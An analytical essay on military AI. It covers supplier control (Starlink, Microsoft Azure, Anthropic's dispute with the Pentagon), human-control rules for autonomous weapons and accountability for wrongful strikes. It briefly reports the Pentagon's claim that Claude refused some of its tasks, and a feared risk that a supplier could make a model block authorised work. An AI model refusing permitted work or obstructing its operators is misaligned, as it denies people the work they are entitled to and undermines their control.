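| Contract terms | The supplier may notice a breach | The supplier has to hear of a breach from somebody else |
| Updates | The supplier can change the software whenever it likes | The customer decides whether to install a new version |
| Access | The supplier can cut it, perhaps within minutes | The supplier has no access to cut, though a licence may expire |
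| Refusals | The supplier can add or remove them | The model makes only the refusals built in before delivery |

A supplier usually has even less control over software inside a weapon, because a munition that carries its own classifier can work without contact with the company that trained the classifier.

A company that can shut off its software still has to know when to do so. A request to find vehicles in a photograph looks much the same whether the customer is planning a strike or an evacuation.

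### Starlink near Crimea

Ukraine's army has relied heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, since 2022. In September 2022, Ukraine sent remotely steered boats full of explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The boats lost their Starlink connection near the coast and washed ashore.

Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea. Musk replied on X that it had never been on there. He had refused an emergency request to activate it as far as Sevastopol, because he thought agreeing would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, writing that the Ukrainians had mistakenly believed the coverage reached Crimea.

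By Musk's own account, then, he knew roughly what the attack was and could prevent it. His refusal also took effect immediately, since SpaceX only had to leave its settings alone. (Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive around Kherson that month. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.)

Blocking service by area is a crude method because it affects every terminal inside the boundary, including those used by medics. In February 2026, SpaceX used a more precise method, working with Ukraine's government to limit service in the country to registered terminals. This cut off many Russian units that were using smuggled terminals.

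The boats stopped because they needed a person to steer them. A weapon that finds its own targets might carry on. Ukraine's Hornet drone would do so if it can select a target without its Starlink connection. Cutting the service would then only take away the operator's chance to abort the attack. A supplier who wants to prevent attacks by such a drone would have to cut the connection before launch and hope that the army keeps the drone on the ground.

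### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to research targets for air strikes in Gaza.

Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of it and had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that the reviewers had relied on the company's own business records without looking at the customer's data.

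Microsoft could stop a category of use, but it could hardly stop a particular strike, because it didn't know which strikes drew on the recordings. It learned of the surveillance from a press investigation, then took seven more weeks to establish enough of the facts to act. Disabling the services was probably quick, but by then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data elsewhere.

Microsoft hosted this data, which gave it far more power than it has over software it only sells. Earlier in 2025, it acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers.

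### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that defence and security agencies use Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation.

Much of what follows comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but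 kept those two bans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

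Once the Pentagon had a Claude model, Anthropic had no way to stop an attack. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it is undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model deployed on the Pentagon's systems, or read what people ask it. The military version contains a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The company also can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anybody uses it.

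The ban on lethal autonomous warfare therefore existed only in the contract. If the Pentagon had broken it, Anthropic would have had to find out and then complain or sue. Anthropic's actual lawsuit, filed on 9 March, won a temporary order in 17 days, which is fast for a court but far too slow to stop an attack.

Refusals built into the model are a possible exception. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic restricted military use through safeguards inside Claude as well as through the contract. Lin's order confirms that the military version has some protections, including training meant to make the model follow human values, but finds that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. According to Courthouse News, the Pentagon says Claude had refused some tasks for it and for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC, at least, was using the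 commercial version, which has more restrictions.

A model trained to refuse certain requests could block one instantly, even in the middle of an operation. But nobody at Anthropic would be judging that operation. The company would have decided months earlier what the model should refuse, as the designer of a target profile decides in advance what a weapon should strike, and couldn't reverse that decision on the day of the operation.

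Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, made the strongest allegation of a veto over particular operations. He said the company's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even if Michael is right, Anthropic could have refused over the phone and so warned the Pentagon that it was about to break a contract, but it could not have stopped the Pentagon from doing so.

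Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later dropped the claim that the company could access deployed models. The remaining, narrower worry is that Anthropic might build something unwanted into the next version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it, and that many other suppliers could also try to hide unwanted functions in an update. This answer is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic was a special danger, but it doesn't show that the other suppliers are safe.

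A second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the worry more seriously. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had issued under another statute. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block authorised work. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that this statute doesn't require a bad motive. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The dissenting judge thought the statute didn't authorise the designation, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

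The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

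### What other laboratories accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for artificial intelligence services. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted that standard before Anthropic's deadline expired.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit can therefore change if the Pentagon changes its policy. OpenAI also said that the models would run only in the cloud, that it would control the safety filters, and that staff with security clearances would be involved. In an internal memo that reached the press, Anthropic's chief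 executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreed safety layer "safety theater".

If OpenAI's description is accurate, it accepted a weaker contractual limit than Anthropic wanted but kept more technical power than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI could presumably tighten a filter during a war, though doing so to block a lawful use might breach the contract. Keeping the models in the cloud also makes them a poor fit for a munition that has to work when an enemy jams its link, but a command computer that picks targets for other weapons could still use them.

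The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's contract for classified work lets the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The contract says the models are not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but this is little more than a statement of shared intent, because the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

### Should a company have a veto?

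The main argument for letting suppliers refuse is that they know their own products. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and he didn't question the military's expertise in running operations. He considers frontier models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. A company that has watched its model fail in thousands of tests may well be right about that, and an army would want the same kind of warning from any other arms supplier.

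The Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. The two sides were arguing more about who should decide than about a planned weapon.

Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes the better argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they cannot remove a chief executive whose software fails to load during a missile attack. The executive may also have commercial reasons to refuse, or to keep quiet about misuse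 by a valuable customer.

This is a strong objection to switching software off during a battle, when the company can't know what else depends on it. It is a much weaker objection to refusing a sale, because a company that states its limits before signing leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Lin pointed out in March that the Pentagon could "just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

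An army that depends on a product finds it harder to switch suppliers. The Week, citing the Washington Post, reports that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran after the ban. But a supplier has little control over a customer who already has a working copy.

The limit to "lawful" use is also less settled than it sounds, because the Pentagon would usually judge whether its own use was lawful. The supplier, Anthropic, would not necessarily be a better judge, because it couldn't see the requests and would have known nothing about the people near a target.

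One argument against Anthropic in court supports its position on weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried at a hearing in May that the model was "still unpredictable". If it is, the Pentagon has a reason to keep every such model out of autonomous weapons, whichever company makes it.

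One company's refusal has less effect when its competitors accept. The Pentagon lost access to a model it valued and found others. But the refusal made the disagreement public, which gave legislators and voters a chance to take a side.

### Replaceable models

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) want to make such disputes matter less to the state. They worry that a supplier can shape what an army does without giving any orders, by building in refusals, changing versions, threatening to withdraw, or withholding the information needed to work out why the model refused. A person may approve every action and still be limited to the options the supplier's model offers.

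Wei and Shu's remedy is to treat commercial models as interchangeable parts. State-owned software would sit between the models and their users. It would send each task to one of several models, convert the answers into a common format, apply the state's own restrictions and keep a log. The state would decide when to change versions and could return to an old one. Wei and Shu also suggest asking whether a system's mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

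That is a sensible test for a buyer to apply before signing, and most of it would also help investigators afterwards. But the proposal is conceptual, and nobody has shown that the switch would work in combat. Two models given the same photograph may make different mistakes, so staff who have learned when to distrust one would have to learn this again for the other. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. An army that wants to change models in an afternoon needs a second model already tested on the same tasks and people who have practised using it.

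The plan also depends on some supplier accepting the state's terms. If all of them refused a use, the state would have to build its own model or compel a company to provide one, as Hegseth threatened to do. Once the state controls every restriction, nobody outside it can limit how the software is used after delivery, so a government that relaxes its own rules can apply the change the same day.

Wei and Shu add their own restriction that a model's output must never trigger force without an authorised person's approval. This suits software that proposes targets, but it rules out running an autonomous weapon on the model.

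## Which human controls do the rules require, and who answers when they fail?

OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction is only as strict as those rules, and Pentagon policy requires less human control than some Pentagon officials think.

### The American directive

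The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2017 and 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz (2025), who worked in the office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required* that this means an informed human decision before the use of force. The drafters deliberately left the phrase "human in the loop" out of the directive.

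Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile used in a battle where communications have failed. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch. In his view, the commander and the operator have both supplied human judgment, as they do with today's AMRAAM. He says the same of an uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers and that fires its missiles when it identifies one.

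He would drop the labels "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, because they suggest continuous supervision that even many conventional weapons don't have. The American government rejects "meaningful human control" for the same reason. (Nuclear weapons are an exception. A 2022 policy keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.)

This is a fair objection to any standard that would outlaw a missile from 1991. But bombers in open sky are an easy case, and Horowitz concedes that an autonomous tank would need much more human oversight. "Appropriate" therefore has to cover everything from a missile nobody can stop to a tank somebody watches constantly, and the directive sets no minimum.

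The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before the armed forces field them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapons work as intended and that forces can use them lawfully. Research, experiments and prototypes don't need this approval, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

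Non-lethal weapons are exempt, and so are weapons that defend bases and ships, such as the Phalanx gun. Horowitz thinks the ordinary reviews are enough for these weapons because forces have used them for decades. Patriot, which also defends fixed sites, is a less reassuring precedent, because tests had already revealed one of the faults behind its 2003 accidents.

The directive is ambiguous about whether a human must be able to stop an attack. It requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or request further input from an operator. A timer could satisfy that rule without giving anyone the power to recall the weapon. But the directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended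 ways. Horowitz's missile seems to fail that test. Reviewers might accept it anyway because its flight is so short, but that reasoning would be harder to apply to a drone that searches for nine hours.

### Judgment across the whole engagement

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) finds that the directive explains how to get approval to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little guidance on when they may use one. He proposes that the Pentagon define appropriate judgment across the whole engagement, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activation. His proposal is not official policy.

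Deveraux's proposal has four parts. The people who plan for and launch these weapons would need special training and certification. A commander would have to complete a lawful planning process with certified staff, which Deveraux thinks would satisfy the requirement for judgment. The staff would work through a checklist and set restrictions for each mission. After an unintended attack, the forces would have to report and investigate it, perhaps using a database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents.

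The checklist and the database are good ideas. Staff who have to write down which civilian vehicles might use a road are more likely to think of the school bus, and a commander in one unit could learn from a mistake in another. But Deveraux justifies the plan by saying that humans are always in control of autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. This is the wider-loop argument again, and it is equally true of a landmine. (He does in fact discuss mines, as a precedent for leaving lethal decisions to devices that nobody supervises.)

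Deveraux also warns against reserving launch authority for unnecessarily senior commanders. A local commander may know the area better than a general, which favours delegation, but usually has fewer lawyers and analysts to help with the checklist.

British policy is similarly flexible. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A British commander could therefore comply by choosing a target type, an area and a time, even with no way to recall the weapon.

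### Touch points and guiding principles

In 2018 the CCW's expert group tried a diagram. It showed six "touch points" at which people deal with a weapon:

0. political direction before development;
1. research and development;
2. testing, evaluation and certification;
3. deployment, training, command and control;
4. use and abort;
5. assessment after use.

The diagram puts abort and use at the same touch point. It helped by making delegates discuss particular tasks instead of "the loop". It showed where people could exercise control but did not settle whether they had to do so at every point, so a state could answer a complaint about the fourth touch point by describing its work at the second.

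The group's 11 guiding principles, completed in 2019, left the same opening. Under them, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and accountability can't pass to machines. States should review new weapons, guard them against hacking and theft, and operate them within a responsible chain of human command. Interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with the law, but it "may take various forms" and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. None of the 11 principles mentions the ability to abort an attack.

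### The text of September 2026

The report that the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 is more specific. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the agreed elements a week later, in a session on the review conference transcribed by the United Nations. People must exercise control and judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and the text specifies how. States should reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life. It must be possible to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The text also includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

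The draft lost a good deal of text in the last week of talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that In den Bosch presented a new version on 3 September. He had deleted a paragraph because some states wouldn't accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that already exist. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph covered manufacturing, among other things. Switzerland warned that weakening the text further could endanger the whole package.

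More cuts followed anyway. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The American position is odd because the Pentagon's own directive requires autonomous weapons to be, as Deveraux quotes it, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The United States may object less to the practice than to an international text that requires it.

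Under the controls that remain, states must carry out legal reviews before use, in accordance with their own obligations. During planning, the commander must be able to find out what the weapon is likely to do. In den Bosch changed this requirement in the draft of 3 September because he thought actual understanding was hard to ensure. After the change, people only had to be able to understand the weapon. A commander who never opens the test report might meet that standard, which is a weakness.

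The GGE on LAWS's working draft of December 2025 listed possible limits on an attack, including the type of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A later draft would also have ensured that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters. That rule would help prevent a munition from changing its own mission, for example by crossing a river because its software predicts that the commander would approve. The rule probably survived in some form. According to the United Nations, Türkiye stated for the record on the last day of the talks that paragraph 36(d) doesn't prevent a weapon from performing autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised.

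The same draft included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and Human Rights Watch urged states to keep it. In den Bosch didn't mention deactivation in his summary, and Human Rights Watch doesn't list it among either the text's strengths or the cuts. Even if the provision is still there, it may offer little protection. A switch that works only within sight of the launcher can deactivate a weapon, but not one about to hit a bus 40 km away. Türkiye also declared that the text doesn't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. No other delegation answered the statement in that session, but one state's reading doesn't bind the others.

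The elements aren't binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations, and that "must" only reflects duties each state already has. According to a post on the Lieber Institute's site, the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law. That seems fair on human control but too harsh on the definition of an autonomous weapon, which states had failed to agree on for a decade.

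### Two more years

The states then had to decide what to do with the text at the Review Conference of November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has two years to do so. It can recommend that the result become a binding protocol, but the parties have not promised to make it one.

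Because the CCW works by consensus, any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations in September, including 70 parties to the convention, or about 55% of its members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. A majority that large could in principle write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

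Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

The United States told the group in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It preferred to spell out existing rules and practical ways to follow them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment. In November it asked for five more years of talks instead of two, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. The same article says the United States, Russia and Israel all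 reject binding rules in principle.

The American legal point is stronger than campaigners tend to admit, because no treaty in force specifies when a human must exercise control over an autonomous weapon. The lack of such a rule is also a good argument for writing one, since armies that disagree about when control is required can all claim to obey the law.

Austria argued in September that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Germany wants to ban autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control and regulate the rest. It would take part in negotiations on a binding protocol, but it didn't rule out a weaker mandate that all the parties could support.

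The ICRC wants more than the September text contains. In its working paper for the last session, it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the middle of the November conference, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. Afterwards, the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, according to Anews.

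Under the ICRC's rule, a munition could target tanks but not lorries. This would make errors less likely, but a classifier could still mistake a bus for a tank.

### Who answers for a strike on a school bus?

Suppose a commander sends the imaginary munition to look for a tank in a valley with a main road. It can search for up to 40 minutes while an operator supervises over a radio link. In the 25th minute, the software classifies a school bus as an armoured vehicle. The munition dives, nobody aborts the attack, and twelve children die.

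Humanitarian law imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines. An earlier chair of the expert group made this point in a text that Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes. Courts therefore can't try the munition itself. Not every wrongful strike is a crime, and a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew or intended.

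The First Additional Protocol makes it a war crime to attack civilians wilfully. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without justification, and negligent if they should have known of the risk but didn't. Recklessness is generally not enough at the International Criminal Court, whose statute normally requires that a person mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

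A programmer who deliberately trained the classifier to attack buses could be guilty of a war crime, but might argue that they did the work before the war began. Far more likely, nobody thought to include school buses in the training images, which is careless but usually not a war crime. The case would be more serious if the engineers had seen the munition attack buses in tests and concealed the results.

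It would also be hard to decide which engineer to charge. One person collected the images, another wrote the labelling instructions, and a third set the threshold at 0.90 because a manager wanted fewer missed tanks. Each may have made a defensible choice without knowing what the others had done.

Families could try to sue the manufacturer instead. In the United States, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, protects a military contractor from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. The last condition at least gives contractors a good reason to share their worst test results with the government.

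**The commander** chose the valley and the hour, so a prosecutor would probably investigate him or her first. With 50 civilian vehicles and a 1% error rate, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 39%. A commander who knew this and launched anyway to destroy one parked tank would struggle to deny recklessness. If the test report gave an error rate of one in 10,000, the chance would fall to about 0.5%, and the same decision might be reasonable even though the same children died.

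If a commander never asked for the report, a court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a commander who was simply too busy to ask is at most negligent. The law of war crimes therefore partly protects commanders who don't know how their weapons fail. Military law can make up for some of this, because armies can punish neglect of duty without proving a war crime. Deveraux's certification would also help, since a commander who had passed a course on the munition's error rates could hardly claim to be unaware of them.

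Prosecutors sometimes use another doctrine, command responsibility. A commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is appealing because "should have known" is a lower standard than intent.

But the doctrine assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime. A munition can't commit one, because it has no intentions, and a commander can't deter it with a court martial. Extending the rule to machines would make the commander guilty of a crime that no one committed. This is another problem with the idea that commanders should treat autonomous machines like subordinates. The doctrine still applies to the people around the munition. If an operator had been ignoring buses for weeks and the commander knew, the commander could be held responsible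 for that operator's crimes.

**The operator** had a link and didn't use it to stop the attack. Whether the operator is to blame depends on what the video showed in the seconds before the strike. If the bus was clearly visible for 20 seconds and the operator decided to let the attack continue, that could be a war crime. If jamming cut the video before the dive, the operator did nothing wrong. An operator who saw a grey rectangle labelled "target" and believed the label may have made an honest mistake of fact, which is a defence if it means that the operator lacked the required intent.

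Operators are easy to blame because they were present when the system failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls them a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a failure that began elsewhere, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. The officer in the F/A-18 case may be an example, if Hawley is right that an Army board wanted a reprimand after the Army had spent years training people to trust the system.

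### The responsibility gap

Quite possibly, none of these people is guilty of anything. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Sparrow argued that the programmers can't fairly answer for choices they could neither predict nor control, especially if they had warned of the risk, and that the commander can't either if the machine really picks its own targets. He also argued that punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. He thought a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

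The usual reply is that responsibility moves to earlier decisions. Schmitt and Thurnher say that whoever programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable, and so is a commander who uses a weapon where it can't operate lawfully. Horowitz likewise holds the commander who authorised the mission accountable for what the aircraft attacks. People also answer for risks they create in everyday life. Someone who leaves a dangerous dog in a playground is responsible if it bites somebody, even though they didn't choose the victim.

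Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) rejects this separation of responsibility from control and argues that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

The reply works when the earlier decision was bad. A commander who accepts a 39% chance of hitting civilians for the sake of one tank is to blame, even without choosing the bus as a target. The reply works much less well when everyone acted reasonably but their actions together killed people. The commander can still be called "responsible", as a minister is for a department, without being guilty of anything. In many statements about accountability, it isn't clear whether the speaker means this kind of responsibility or guilt.

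Such gaps also exist without autonomous weapons. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. They had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. American investigators found breaches of the laws of war, but the military said the attack wasn't a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

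So Sparrow's argument is too broad if it condemns every weapon that can kill people without leaving anybody guilty. But autonomous weapons probably make the problem worse. At Kunduz, investigators could ask the crew why they had fired at that building. In the valley, no person decided to attack that bus, and investigators can't get an explanation from the trained classifier. They would need the sensor images, the scores, the software version and the orders given to the munition. The loss of "traceability" from the September text matters because, without such records, it may be impossible to tell whether a commander was unlucky or reckless.

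Some states want new rules to close gaps in accountability, In den Bosch said in a March Reuters report carried by ThePrint. A clear duty could help a prosecutor. If the law required commanders to read the error rates and watch the road before a launch, a commander who did neither would have broken a rule, and the prosecutor would not have to establish what the commander was thinking.

### Can the state answer instead?

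The families can have a claim against the state even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, including acts that disobey orders, and must pay compensation, where appropriate, for breaches of the law. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. There is no separate requirement of intent or negligence. Because soldiers launched the munition, the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

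The responsibility that lawyers sometimes call strict is strict only in attributing the conduct to the state. The families would still have to show a breach, and the duty to verify a target requires only what is feasible. If the staff watched the road, tested the munition properly and limited its flight, the state may have broken no rule even though it killed twelve children. If they sent the munition over a main road at eight in the morning without checking, the state has probably broken the law, even if no court could convict anyone.

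Claims over a breach are also hard to enforce. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts couldn't hear claims against Germany for crimes its armed forces committed in the Second World War, because states are immune from such cases in each other's courts. Victims therefore usually depend on their own government to press a claim. Iran sued the United States over Iran Air Flight 655, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting liability. Even with identified victims and a government pressing their case, the settlement took nearly eight years. A family in an area with no effective government would probably get less, or nothing.

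The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts", under which states would have to answer for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. States could go further and pay for every civilian an autonomous weapon attacks by mistake, whether or not anyone broke a rule. They have already accepted a similar rule in a 1972 convention, which makes a state that launches an object into space liable for the damage it does on the ground, however careful the state was. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

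The comparison is imperfect, because satellites rarely fall on anyone, while wars kill civilians every day. A state might also rather pay a few thousand dollars for each mistake than fix the munition, and the families wouldn't learn from a payment who had been careless. But automatic compensation would help people whom criminal law can't. If the payments were large enough, they would also give defence ministries a financial reason to buy the radio link, add school buses to the training images and keep the flight short.
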